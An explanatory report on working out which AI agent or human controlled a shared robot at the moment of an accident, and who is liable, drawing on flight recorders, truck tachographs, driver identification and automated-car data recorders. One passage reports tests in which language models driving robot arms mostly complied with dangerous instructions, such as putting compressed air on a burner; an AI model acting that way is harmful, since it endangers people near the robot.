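# Establishing Which AI Agent Controlled a Shared Robot, and Who Answers for It

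## How one robot comes to run several AI agents

A general-purpose robot can do many kinds of work, such as carrying supplies, greeting visitors or wiping tables, depending on the software it runs. Its body consists of motors, sensors, on-board computers and the maker's built-in software. Other programs, which need not come from the maker, tell the body what to do. In one day, an owner can download a skill, rent a language model over the internet, and let a person in another building take the controls, all on the same machine. If that machine injures someone, investigators have to find out which controller, meaning the program or person commanding the body, produced the movement. That finding is called attribution. Courts and insurers then have to settle who pays. The structure of robot software makes both jobs harder than they would be for a machine with one program and one supplier.

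### From an instruction to a movement

A request such as "clear the counter" passes through several programs before any motor turns. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a project at Stanford and Caltech, describes a common arrangement of three systems. System 2 is a vision-language model, a large model that takes in pictures and text and plans what to do next. System 1 is a policy, a trained program that turns sensor readings and instructions into commands for the body. System 0 is a motion controller, which turns those commands into coordinated movement. Safety software can override all three.

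The planner and the policy can be separate models. In the pair that Google DeepMind (2025) released, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 plans the work and passes each step, in ordinary language, to Gemini Robotics 1.5, which performs it. This helps investigators, because an instruction like "pick up the blue cup" is easy to store and read afterwards.

A policy's output is harder to interpret. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), an open-source framework for testing AI-controlled robots, represents the core of a policy as a function, F: O × S → A⁺ × S. The function takes an observation (from O) and whatever the policy has stored from earlier moments (its internal state, from S). It returns a sequence of one or more actions, known as an action chunk, and a new internal state. Because of the internal state, the same policy can respond differently to the same camera picture.

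In *Predicting Body-Part Engagement for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026), the policy outputs a chunk of K actions at time t, (aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁), and a whole-body controller converts each action into joint commands. The policy therefore sets movements slightly in advance. In *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026), a benchmark for a low-cost robot arm, policies act 30 times a second. At that rate a chunk of 30 actions lasts one second, and a person can walk into the arm's path in less time than that. Some systems check between actions. After each one, the framework of Leet and colleagues either runs the next action in the chunk or calls the policy again with a new image.

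Motion controllers can work much faster than this. The one in Helix 02, Figure AI's control system for humanoids, is a small neural network that makes corrections 1,000 times a second, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. A humanoid's controller has to keep the robot balanced while the legs, waist and arms all move together, which the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) singles out as a difficulty. As a result, the body can make movements that no higher-level program commanded. *Physical AI* (2026) describes HOMIE, a system for Unitree's G1 humanoid, in which a visual policy sets targets only for the arms, the hands and the body's height. A separate learned controller makes the robot walk or squat as its upper body shifts. If one of those steps knocked someone over, an investigator who had only the policy's output would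 find no command for it.

Safety software can change the movement again. Leet and colleagues use programs called guards, which review each action before the robot executes it. A guard can alter the action, or reject it and end the trial. One common guard trims commands to the limits of the hardware, and another caps how far the robot can move in a single action. Guards are needed in practice. In tests the paper cites, a policy based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra damaged the hardware.

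Protective behaviour can also come from the planner, at the top of the stack. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that this newer planner stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. An owner who replaces the planner loses that protection unless the new planner or the maker's software supplies it.

These programs often run on different computers. In *ATLAS* (2026), a study that used the G1, the motion tracker ran on the robot while an external PC did the vision-language work, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, notes that language-model agents leave long gaps between commands because the models are slow and internet speeds are limited. A command can therefore reach the robot well after the camera took the picture that prompted it.

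### Changing one part and keeping the rest

An investigator has to distinguish between models, policies, personas and agents, which everyday speech conflates. A model is a set of learned numbers called weights, so different weights mean a different model. A policy is a model trained to produce movement. A persona is the name, voice, instructions and memory that a model presents to people, and one model can have several. An agent is a model or policy together with its persona, settings and tools, which an owner can swap in or out as one unit.

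Changing a persona can be as easy as editing a text file. Huh and colleagues gave their model its role with an instruction that began "You are a kitchen robot". Rewriting that line to describe a hospital receptionist and picking a new voice would create a new persona with the same model weights.

The software around a model also affects how well it uses a body. Hickok tested one language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 60 simulated tabletop tasks without changing its weights. It succeeded on 35% of them when it called the robot's tools directly, and on 67% when it wrote code through a different harness (the software that connects a model to a robot). When it also handed the grasping to a separate policy, it succeeded on 85%. In *Know Your Body*, Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) raised task completion on real robots from 25% to 75% by giving a model with frozen weights a stored description of how the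 robot's parts move and what they do, which the system revised as evidence came in. They ran only 32 trials, but the gap is large.

The opposite case, in which the weights change and everything else stays, is also real. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the researchers saved an agent's experience in documents and gave these to a weaker model, whose success rate then rose. A hospital could treat its receptionist the same way, keeping the name, the voice and the notes on regular visitors while replacing the model underneath. Visitors would probably not notice. (Researchers who study how people see robots call it re-embodiment when a persona moves to another body, and co-embodiment when several share one.)

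Such a hidden change can affect safety. Leet and colleagues connected six language models in turn to the same pair of robot arms, put a knife, a loaf and a baby doll on the table, and told each model to "stab the thing that's not the bread please". Four of the six refused in most of their 20 trials, so whether this robot stabs the doll depends on which model controls it. But on three other dangerous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, no model refused more than 5% of the time.

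Engineers replace the lower layers too. Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a learned motion controller that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. *Physical AI* explains that in HOMIE, a task model can replace the human operator while the controller that regulates body motion keeps running.

### What owners can already swap

Unitree is one of two companies that run app stores for robots. It opened a test version of its store, UniStore, in December 2025. Owners connect a robot to a phone app and install motion routines from the cloud with one click. Users can also upload models they have trained. Liao (2025), in *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing*, listed three routines at the start: Funny Actions, Twist Dance and Bruce Lee. When the store opened fully in May 2026, it worked with the G1 and offered actions such as dancing, boxing and striding, according to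 CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem*.

The other store belongs to OpenMind, a software company. Robotics & Automation News reported that at launch the store supported robots from ten hardware makers and held five applications, all written by OpenMind, for autonomous movement, social behaviour and privacy. The company's operating system, OM1, lets developers define models, behaviours and task logic in small configuration files, so two agents on the same robot may differ in little more than their configuration file.

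So far, these stores have mostly offered motion routines and simple applications. Liphardt forecasts thousands of apps, including ones for nursing and cleaning. But the question of who answers for an app already applies to a boxing routine written by a stranger, because that code swings a humanoid's arms.

Other kinds of controller are further along in deployment. In *General-purpose pop-up robot store opens in New York, featuring Chinese makers*, Liu (2026) quotes the co-founder of IntBot, a Silicon Valley startup, as saying that its talking robots already work in hotels and airports, and that about 500 travellers a day speak to one of them in a South Korean terminal. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that the maker of the 1X NEO, a household humanoid, sells it with remote supervision by a company expert for chores that the robot cannot yet do alone.

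General language models have also quickly become robot controllers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that frontier models could not control humanoids without a pretrained policy and mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves. In September, Huh and colleagues left out the System 1 policy and let the language model choose directly from a library of ready-made skills: navigate, pick, place, open a drawer. In a kitchen new to the system, a G1 directed by OpenAI's Astra model tidied up and fetched medicine from a drawer. The researchers call the language model in their design "plug-and-play", a property that makes attribution difficult.

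By November there was a broader test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which gave language models a simulated G1 and ten household and light industrial tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. Each model had five practice episodes per task before the test, and only the notes and code it wrote during practice carried over. An agent therefore kept what it had learned about its body in a folder of files that anyone could copy, edit or delete.

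Owners have a reason to keep swapping the agents that run their robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot policies. In November 2026, general language models held the top two places, and nine of the top ten policies had come out within the previous three months.

Even a single set of weights may be the work of more than one company. Robbyant, a subsidiary of the Chinese firm Ant Group, builds models for other companies' robots using training data from 17 robot brands. *What if robots could share the same brain?* (Wu, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the robot maker Leju retrained Robbyant's LingBot-VLA 2.0 on data from its own humanoids and launched the result as KUAVO-VLA-1.0. If a robot running that model moved dangerously, the cause could lie in either company's training.

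### A hospital robot's day

The following case is invented, though each kind of controller in it has a real counterpart. A hospital owns one two-armed robot. Its schedule on the day of an accident looks like this:

| Time | Controller | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00 to 12:00 | Policy A | Delivers supplies to the wards |
| 12:00 to 14:00 | Agent B, whose model runs in the cloud | Receives visitors at the front desk |
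| 14:00 to 14:20:00 | A remote human | Operates the body from another building |
| From 14:20:00 | Policy C, a downloaded skill | Cleans |
| All day | The maker's motion and safety software | Keeps the body steady and can stop or change any movement |

At 14:20:03 the robot's arm strikes a visitor.

C had been in control of the robot for three seconds, so it is the obvious suspect. But the remote human may have sent the arm towards a shelf just before signing off, and the arm may still have been moving there. B may never have disconnected properly. C may have sent a harmless command, to which the motion software added a correction for balance. Or C may have sent a dangerous one that the safety software should have blocked.

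The accident raises three separate questions. The first is which weights, instructions and settings were loaded on the robot at 14:20:03, which can be answered from files. The second is what commanded the arm. This has to be established from events rather than files, because C could have been loaded but idle while an older command played out. The third is who is legally responsible for the injury. Even with proof that C sent the command, a court would still have to choose among C's developer, the store that distributed it, the hospital that installed it and the maker whose safety software did not stop the blow.

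The question about files is the easiest to answer with existing tools. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard procedure computes from a file. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one of the billions of numbers in a set of weights gives a completely different one. The hospital could compute the hash of its copy of C and compare it with the one the developer published. A match would show that the two files are the same, but not whether C is safe. An agent also has instructions, settings and code besides its weights, so a full check needs a manifest, which is a signed list of the hashes of all the agent's parts.

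A digital signature ties a file to whoever vouches for it. The developer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, which anyone with the public key can check. The check fails if someone has altered the file or signed it with another key. A valid signature on C would show that someone with the developer's private key had signed exactly this file, but not that C was running at 14:20:03. Someone who had stolen the key could also produce a valid signature.

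To determine what commanded the arm, investigators need a log, a record of events and their times. The useful entries would be the end of the remote human operator's session, the start of C's, and every command to the arm around that moment. Ideally, each command would include the number of a control lease, an exclusive permission to command part of the body. The times in a log can also be wrong if a computer's clock is wrong. If the clock on the operator's computer were four seconds slow, a command sent at 14:20:02, after C had taken over, would be logged at 14:19:58, before the handover.

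## What flight recorders show about who was flying

Airliners have a smaller version of the same problem, because two pilots and an autopilot can all control one aircraft, and control passes between them several times in a flight. After a crash, investigators work out who was flying from two sets of records. The flight data recorder stores measurements from the aircraft's systems, and the cockpit voice recorder stores sound. On some newer aircraft, such as the Boeing 787, a single unit records both.

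### What the recorders capture

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, requires airliners built since 2002 to record 88 kinds of measurement, including speed, altitude, engine thrust and the positions of the controls. Measurements that can change faster are recorded more often, so the recorder samples vertical acceleration eight times a second but checks whether the autopilot is on only once a second. The FAA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, both require the recorder to keep at least the last 25 hours of data.

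Flight recorders store the pilots' inputs and the aircraft's response in separate channels, which is their most useful feature for attribution. If the elevator (the surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down) moved while neither pilot touched the controls and the autopilot was on, the autopilot probably moved it. Other channels record the autopilot's mode, such as holding an altitude. US rules require recorders to capture both pilots' inputs if their controls can move independently.

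The voice recorder also records each pilot's headset microphone on its own channel, so investigators can usually tell which seat a voice came from. Another microphone picks up the sound of the whole cockpit. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that investigators can work out engine speed and the times of events from engine sounds, warnings and clicks in the background.

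Voice recorders held 30 minutes of sound when they came into use in 1966, and later models held two hours. When the memory is full, the newest sound replaces the oldest. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where other aircraft were waiting. By the time the airline's officials realised how serious this was, the recorder had overwritten the sound of the event. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the US, listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which sound had been overwritten, and has since counted at least 14 more.

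The NTSB asked for 25-hour voice recorders in 2018. ICAO and the European Union already had such a rule for large aircraft built from 2021, and the FAA issued its own in February 2026. The FAA estimated the extra cost at no more than about $5,209 per aircraft. The US requirement covers airliners built since 16 May 2025, and existing ones must comply by 16 May 2030, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*.

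The memory sits in an armoured case. ED-112A, the industry standard that regulators use, requires the case to protect the data through an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, ten hours at 260°C, and the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, and all 228 people on board died. Search teams recovered both flight recorders almost two years later from a depth of about 3,900 metres, and their data was still readable. The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, published its final report in 2012.

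At 02:10:05, after ice crystals had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling (losing lift because the wing meets the air at too steep an angle). The co-pilot in the right-hand seat announced that he had the controls. The data recorder shows his stick moving back, which raised the nose, and further nose-up inputs after the stall warning sounded. For this part of the flight, the flight mode, the stick movements and the voice recording all indicate that he was flying.

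Later, the voice and data recordings no longer match. The two sticks on an A330 have no mechanical link. If both pilots move them, the computers add the inputs together, up to one stick's full travel, unless a pilot presses a button that gives his own stick priority. At 02:11:37 the left-hand pilot said that control was passing to his side and took priority. The right-hand pilot took it back almost immediately without saying anything. An investigator with only the voice recording would have concluded that the left-hand pilot was flying from then on. About two minutes later, the data recorder captured both sticks moving at once, so the aircraft was responding to the sum of both pilots' commands.

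The same thing can happen on a robot when commands from two controllers reach the arm at the same time. A log of the arm's final movement would show only their combined effect, so investigators would need a separate record of each input to work out what each controller contributed.

The BEA found it harder to establish why the co-pilot kept pulling back. The data recorder stored the speed displayed on the left-hand instruments but not on the right-hand ones, where he was looking. It also didn't record the guidance bars on his display, which may have prompted him to raise the nose. The BEA recommended recording the missing data and adding a camera that films the instrument panel. This is an argument for recording the camera images and instructions that a robot's policy receives, as well as the commands it issues.

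### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. The aircraft carried two combined recorders, one in the tail and one near the front. According to the Indian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025), the tail unit was too badly damaged for investigators to download by conventional means. The front unit, which has its own backup power, yielded about 49 hours of flight data and two hours of audio.

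The data give this sequence, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:08:39 | The aircraft leaves the ground |
| About 08:08:42 | It reaches its top speed of 180 knots. Immediately afterwards both engines' fuel switches go from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart |
| About 08:08:52 | The switch for engine 1 returns to RUN |
| 08:08:56 | The switch for engine 2 returns to RUN |
| About 08:09:05 | A pilot sends a distress call |
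| 08:09:11 | The recording ends |

In the wreckage, investigators found both fuel switches in the RUN position. Without the recorder, they could not have told from the switches that they had ever been moved. The thrust levers were also misleading, because they were found near idle although the data showed them at take-off thrust until impact. Inspecting a robot after an accident carries the same risk, because the agent loaded when investigators arrive may not be the one that was loaded when the arm moved.

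The engine data support the switch data. Both engines slowed after the switches went to CUTOFF, and their temperatures rose again once the switches were back at RUN. But the switch data show only position, so they cannot establish who moved the switches, or whether anyone did. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. The Bureau did not publish the time of this exchange or which pilot said what. It reported that the co-pilot was flying and the captain monitoring, but both pilots can reach the switches, so their roles do not show which of them, if either, moved them.

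The one-second gap is also approximate. If the recorder read each switch once a second, the true gap could be anything from almost zero to almost two seconds. That matters because an electrical fault could affect both switches at once, while a person would probably move them one after the other.

Investigators also had to consider the lock that stops the switches from moving by accident. In 2018 the FAA had warned that some Boeing 737s had fuel switches with the lock disengaged, and the 787's switch has a similar design. Air India did not carry out the suggested inspection, which was voluntary. In July 2026 the Indian government told parliament that an examination of a lock had found nothing abnormal, but news outlets disagreed about which aircraft the lock came from. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) reports that it came from the aircraft that crashed.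 The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) describes a Boeing test that followed a pilot's complaint about another flight, in February 2026. If the second account is right, the result does little to rule out a fault on the crashed aircraft.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same few seconds. The Express Tribune's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026) reports that US officials initially thought the cockpit recording supported the view that the captain had cut the fuel. The Bureau replied at the time that it was too early for definite conclusions. Chitra's *FPJ Exclusive* reports that the Federation of Indian Pilots ran simulator tests and argued that the switches had stayed in RUN during the first seconds, which would point to a systems or electrical failure. Simulator tests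 can show that this explanation is possible, but not that the recorded switch positions are wrong.

By July 2026 the Bureau had looked for further evidence by preparing a transcript of the cockpit sound, interviewing people who had flown with the two pilots, and carrying out a psychological autopsy (a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind) on someone it did not name. It was also waiting for an analysis of data from an engine monitoring unit. Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026) reports that on 18 November a government lawyer told India's Supreme Court the investigation was nearly over and asked for two to three more weeks. The final report was still not public.

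### Who opens the recorder

Recorder data are useful only if people trust whoever reads them. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, makes the country where an accident happens responsible for investigating it and requires the investigating authority to be independent. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can take part, as can the operator's country. After the Ahmedabad crash, the Indian Bureau downloaded the data in its own laboratory in Delhi, with equipment borrowed from the NTSB. Boeing and the engine maker GE sent advisers, who worked under the NTSB's representative. This let the manufacturers contribute their knowledge of the aircraft without having custody of the evidence.

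Annex 13 also says that the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and that courts must deal with blame and liability in separate proceedings. They are kept separate because people who expect punishment say less. In the July court filing that The Express Tribune describes, the Bureau complained that media stories blaming the pilots had made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive".

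This rule has been hard to follow in India. A member of parliament objected that the preliminary report had blamed the crash on pilot error too early. The government answered that the report contained only facts and no conclusion, according to the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Report of AAIB* (2025). That is technically correct, but publishing the exchange about the fuel without the surrounding conversation was bound to draw attention to the pilots.

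Confidentiality adds to the distrust. The Bureau told the Supreme Court that Indian law absolutely forbids it to disclose cockpit recordings to the public or to any outside committee, according to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026). The captain's father and a safety group want a court-supervised investigation, and argue that nobody can trust the result without independent access to the voice recording (Mohanty, *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages*, 2026). Their worry is understandable, since the Bureau belongs to the same ministry that oversees aviation. The NTSB, by contrast, is separate from the FAA and spent years pressing it for longer voice recordings.

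### What carries over to a robot

A robot's recorder can use much of this design, with a separate channel for each controller, a log of the mode, and storage that the agents cannot alter. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed such a recorder, which they called an ethical black box. A robot's recorder would have to sample much more often than an aircraft's. A policy that acts 30 times a second, like those in Hickok's benchmark, could have sent 90 commands in the three seconds before the hospital robot hit the visitor. A recorder that sampled once a second would have kept about three of them.

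The 25-hour limit would be too short for a robot. It would cover the hospital robot's whole day, but a visitor might not report an injury until a week later, and by then the robot would have kept working and overwritten its log, as the Air Canada jet did. Investigators would also need records from at least two computers besides the robot's own, the one that runs agent B's model and the one the remote human uses, whereas an aircraft carries most of what they need in one or two boxes.

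The larger difference is that an airline can name both pilots of any flight before investigators open the recorder. With a robot, the weights behind a name like "policy C" may have changed overnight, so the recorder needs the hash of whatever was loaded at each handover. Sealing the recorder doesn't prove that the hash it received was correct. That requires attestation, in which protected hardware signs a statement about what software the machine has loaded.

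Robots also lack most of what a cockpit voice recorder supplies. On Air France 447, investigators could hear a pilot claim the controls and compare that with his recorded stick inputs. A planner's written instructions are a partial substitute, but two policies sharing an arm would leave no record of a conversation about which one had moved it.

Robot software can attach a lease number to every command it sends to a motor, whereas an aircraft has no way to attach a name to the hand that moves a fuel switch. Designers have to build this in beforehand. If all the controllers send commands through the same connection without identifying themselves, the arm's log will record exactly when it moved but not who caused the movement, like the fuel switch data from Air India 171.

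Aviation's institutions for investigating accidents will be harder to copy than its flight recorders. No treaty like the Chicago Convention assigns an investigator when a robot injures someone. The robot's maker may hold the logs and the only software that can read them, even though it is one of the companies a court could hold liable.

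## How shared and automated vehicles record who was driving

An airline knows which two pilots are in the cockpit, but the owner of a truck, rental car or car-share vehicle is usually somewhere else, and the driver can change several times a day. Trucking laws therefore require drivers to identify themselves to a device in the cab, while rental and car-share companies rely mostly on the booking to identify the driver. In cars that drive themselves for part of a journey, the driver may also be software, and regulators now require some of these cars to record when the software had control.

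### Driver cards in European trucks

EU law normally limits truck drivers to nine hours of driving a day, so inspectors have to know who was driving. They rely on the tachograph, a device in the cab that records driving time, speed and distance. Older tachographs wrote on a paper sheet each day, and inspectors had trouble checking records spread over several sheets. The European Union (1998) introduced a personal driver card in the same law as digital tachographs, to end "the most common abuses" and provide an "indisputable record" of each driver's work. The European Commission's *TRACE II Tachograph Enforcement Guidance* (2023) dates the first mandatory digital tachographs to May 2006 and the first "smart" ones to June 2019.

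The current rules (European Union, 2024) describe a tachograph unit with a memory, a clock and two card readers, one for the driver and one for the co-driver. A separate sensor measures the truck's movement. When the truck moves, the tachograph counts the time as driving for whoever's card is in the driver's slot. Two people who change seats therefore have to swap their cards too, and *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2014) makes each driver responsible for using the correct slot. If they forget, the tachograph will record the passenger as the driver. If the truck moves with no card in the driver's slot, the tachograph logs a separate event that records the driving without a name.

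National authorities issue the cards, which are personal, unique and valid for up to five years, according to a report on EU Monitor. But a tachograph cannot check who inserted the card. A driver who has used up his hours can borrow a colleague's card and keep driving, which produces a complete and technically valid record under the wrong name. Inspectors can catch this only with evidence from outside the device, such as a payslip showing that the card's owner was on holiday. Smart tachographs make it easier to compare the record with such evidence because they also record where the truck was.

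### Unidentified driving in American trucks

US truck drivers log in to an electronic logging device (ELD), which is connected to the engine. The rules for what happens when nobody logs in are unusually detailed. They appear in eCFR's *§ 395.32 Non-authenticated driver logs*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, and in guidance from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the trucking regulator. Suppose a mechanic takes a truck out for 40 minutes to test the brakes and doesn't log in:

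1. As soon as the truck moves, the ELD assigns the driving to an account called "Unidentified Driver". It also displays a warning to stop and log in, as *Functional Requirements*, an unofficial copy of the technical rules, specifies.
2. Once that account has more than 30 minutes of driving in 24 hours, the ELD turns on a fault indicator. FMCSA (2022) guidance requires the indicator to stay on for every driver who logs in to that device on the same day or the next seven.
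3. When the next driver logs in, the ELD prompts her to review the 40 minutes. She must either accept them as her own or state that they are not.
4. The trucking company then reviews whatever is left. It must either assign the time to the right driver or add a note explaining why it has no driver, which is what it would probably do here.
5. The company keeps the record for at least six months and shows it to safety officials on request, as FMCSA (2017) guidance explains.

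If the company disagrees with the driver and thinks the 40 minutes were hers, it can propose a change to her log, but under the rules on editing she has to confirm the change before it takes effect. The ELD record can't settle the disagreement, because it shows only that the truck moved with nobody logged in. But neither side can erase the trip. FMCSA (2022) guidance on unassigned events lists several that stay with the unidentified account even after a driver has accepted the driving time, including the times when the engine started and stopped, and nobody can edit them.

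The company has a stake in how these hours are assigned, though. If a driver is close to her legal limit, both she and her employer may prefer to leave the extra hours under "Unidentified Driver". The fault indicator and the six-month rule give an inspector a chance to notice when this happens often.

Team drivers, who take turns at the wheel, must be logged in at the same time. This has the same weakness as the two card slots in a tachograph, because the device relies on the drivers to record when they change places.

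### What a booking proves

A car-share company's records typically link a customer's account to a car, with the times at which the customer unlocked and returned it, and often its mileage and location. A rental company has a signed contract and a copy of the customer's licence. These records show who was entitled to the car at a given moment. They don't show who drove it, since the customer can hand the keys to a friend at the first petrol station. (Whether the customer or the company has to pay anyway is a question of liability, and the answer may not depend on who drove.)

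Insurers and fleet managers collect more through telematics, which sends data from a vehicle to a company's computers. Many use a dongle, a small device that plugs into the car's diagnostic port. *Automobile Driver Fingerprinting* (Enev, Takakuwa and colleagues, 2016) describes what some of these products measure. The US insurer Progressive looked for hard braking, high speed and driving between midnight and 4 a.m. Fleet trackers alert a manager when a driver speeds, leaves the engine idling or crosses the edge of a permitted area. All of this data describes the car rather than the driver, so if a policyholder's son brakes hard at 2 a.m., the insurer counts it against the policyholder.

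### Recognising drivers by how they drive

Enev and colleagues tested whether the same data could also reveal who was driving. Fifteen people, eight men and seven women, drove the same 2009 saloon car. Each person first did parking and weaving manoeuvres in a closed car park, then drove a loop of about 50 miles around Seattle. Everyone started at the same time of day and listened to the same radio station. A laptop recorded signals that the car already sends over its internal network, such as pedal positions and steering wheel angle.

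The researchers cut these recordings into short overlapping windows and found that three seconds worked best. For each sensor in each window, they calculated 48 statistics, such as the minimum, maximum and spread. They then trained a classifier for each of the 105 possible pairs among the 15 drivers. Each classifier votes on which of its two drivers produced a new sample of driving, and the driver with the most votes wins. The researchers trained the classifiers on 90% of each recording and tested them on the remaining 10%, repeating this ten times with a different tenth held out each time.

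Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The classifiers did far better, though their accuracy depended heavily on the sensor and on how much driving they had:

| Sensor | Car park (8 minutes) | First stretch of road (18 minutes) | Second stretch (135 minutes) | All driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | 50% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Steering angle | 31% | 65% | 83% | 87% |
| Accelerator pedal | 15% | 18% | 30% | 31% |
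| All sensors | 91% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 100% scores are less impressive than they look. A tenth of a driver's full recording is about 16 minutes, so the classifiers had plenty of data for each identification. A tenth of the car park recording is only about 46 seconds, and there the classifiers made mistakes even with every sensor. The training and test data also came from the same trip, so the classifiers could have learned something about that day's traffic instead of the driver. The results held when Enev and colleagues trained on the car park and tested on the road, which makes this less likely. They also tested the method on other days, but with only one of the drivers, who made five round trips to a nearby town. It identified that driver correctly 91% of the time.

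The most useful test for investigators may be the one in which the researchers removed this driver from the training data and tested the same trips again. The votes were spread across the other 14 people, with each getting roughly 8%. Investigators can easily leave the true driver off their list of suspects, and a method that always gave a confident answer would then lead them to accuse an innocent person.

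Other studies suggest that the task gets harder with more people or less suitable data. A 2007 study that Enev and colleagues cite used a van fitted with special sensors and identified 77% of samples correctly among 274 drivers. Another identified only 31% among nine drivers. *Vehicle Self-Surveillance* (2016) describes a method for the narrower task of telling a car's owner from anyone else. With data from 31 volunteers, the method recognised the owner with 97% accuracy and prevented impersonation 91% of the time. Hallac, Sharang and colleagues worked with engineers from Volkswagen and Audi on a method that needs only data from the few seconds a car takes to turn a corner (*Driver Identification Using Automobile Sensor Data from a Single Turn*, 2017).

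Such figures can mislead a court. Suppose that the owner and her brother were equally likely to have been driving, and that the method correctly identifies the owner 97% of the time but mistakes her brother for her 9% of the time. If it names the owner, the probability that she was driving is 0.97/(0.97 + 0.09), or about 92%. If other evidence had already made the brother nine times as likely to have been the driver, the same result would put that probability at only about 54%. Driving style is therefore best used to check a booking or a log-in, and the same would apply to identifying a robot's policy from its movements.

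### Recorders for cars that share the driving

When software does part of the driving, investigators have to establish whether the human or the system was in control. UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries use to approve cars, was the first international rule to require a record of this. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways. The original text, as Lexploria reproduces it, limited them to 60 km/h and to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier separating opposing traffic. While the system is active, it does all the driving, but the human can override it at any time.

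The regulation requires a data storage system for automated driving, usually shortened to DSSAD. It makes an entry when:

- someone switches the system on or off, or overrides it with the steering wheel or a pedal
- the system asks the driver to take over
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- the system begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop because the driver has not responded
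- the car detects a collision
- the system or the car has a severe failure

Each entry has a date, a time and, where relevant, a reason, so an investigator can tell whether the driver pressed the off button or grabbed the wheel, and whether the system asked for help because of roadworks or a failed sensor.

The entries must also make it possible to identify the software in the car at the time. A manufacturer can use an identification number for the approved software. That number has to change only when an update requires a new or extended approval, so two slightly different versions can share a number, although a hash would distinguish them.

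The clock has a resolution of one second and may be wrong by up to a second. That is precise enough for a crash in the middle of a long stretch of automated driving, but not for one just after a takeover. Suppose the log shows that the driver took the wheel at 14:05:16 and that the car hit something at 14:05:17. As with the fuel switches on Air India 171, the real gap could be anywhere from near zero to almost two seconds. At 60 km/h, a car covers about 17 metres in a second. If the gap was close to zero, the driver had no time to react. The regulation requires the order of entries with the same timestamp to be clear, so an investigator would at least know that the takeover came first.

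Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, advised the British government on what a better recorder should store. They work at TRL, a British transport research company, and asked its crash investigators which data were essential and which merely useful. They recommended keeping the simple time-stamped entries and adding a detailed recording around each important event, including the human's use of the controls and any faults in the system. They argue that entries confirming that the system was in control also establish who is liable, which is the manufacturer or, in Great Britain, the company that obtained authorisation for the car. That works when the system had been driving for some time, but it is much less certain in the second or two after a human takes over, when the human may be dealing with a situation that the software created.

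On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted a broader regulation for cars whose software can do all the driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that these cars must also have a DSSAD and that manufacturers must monitor how the cars perform on the road. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

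A proposed change to the draft, listed on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, would require camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The images could show whether a pedestrian was visible when the system handed over control. After the Air France 447 crash, investigators similarly asked for a camera to film the instruments.

In Germany, section 63a of the Road Traffic Act requires the car to store its position and the time, both from satellite navigation, whenever control passes between the driver and the automated system. The car must do the same when the system prompts the driver to take over or develops a technical fault. The section does not require the car to store its speed or the software version.

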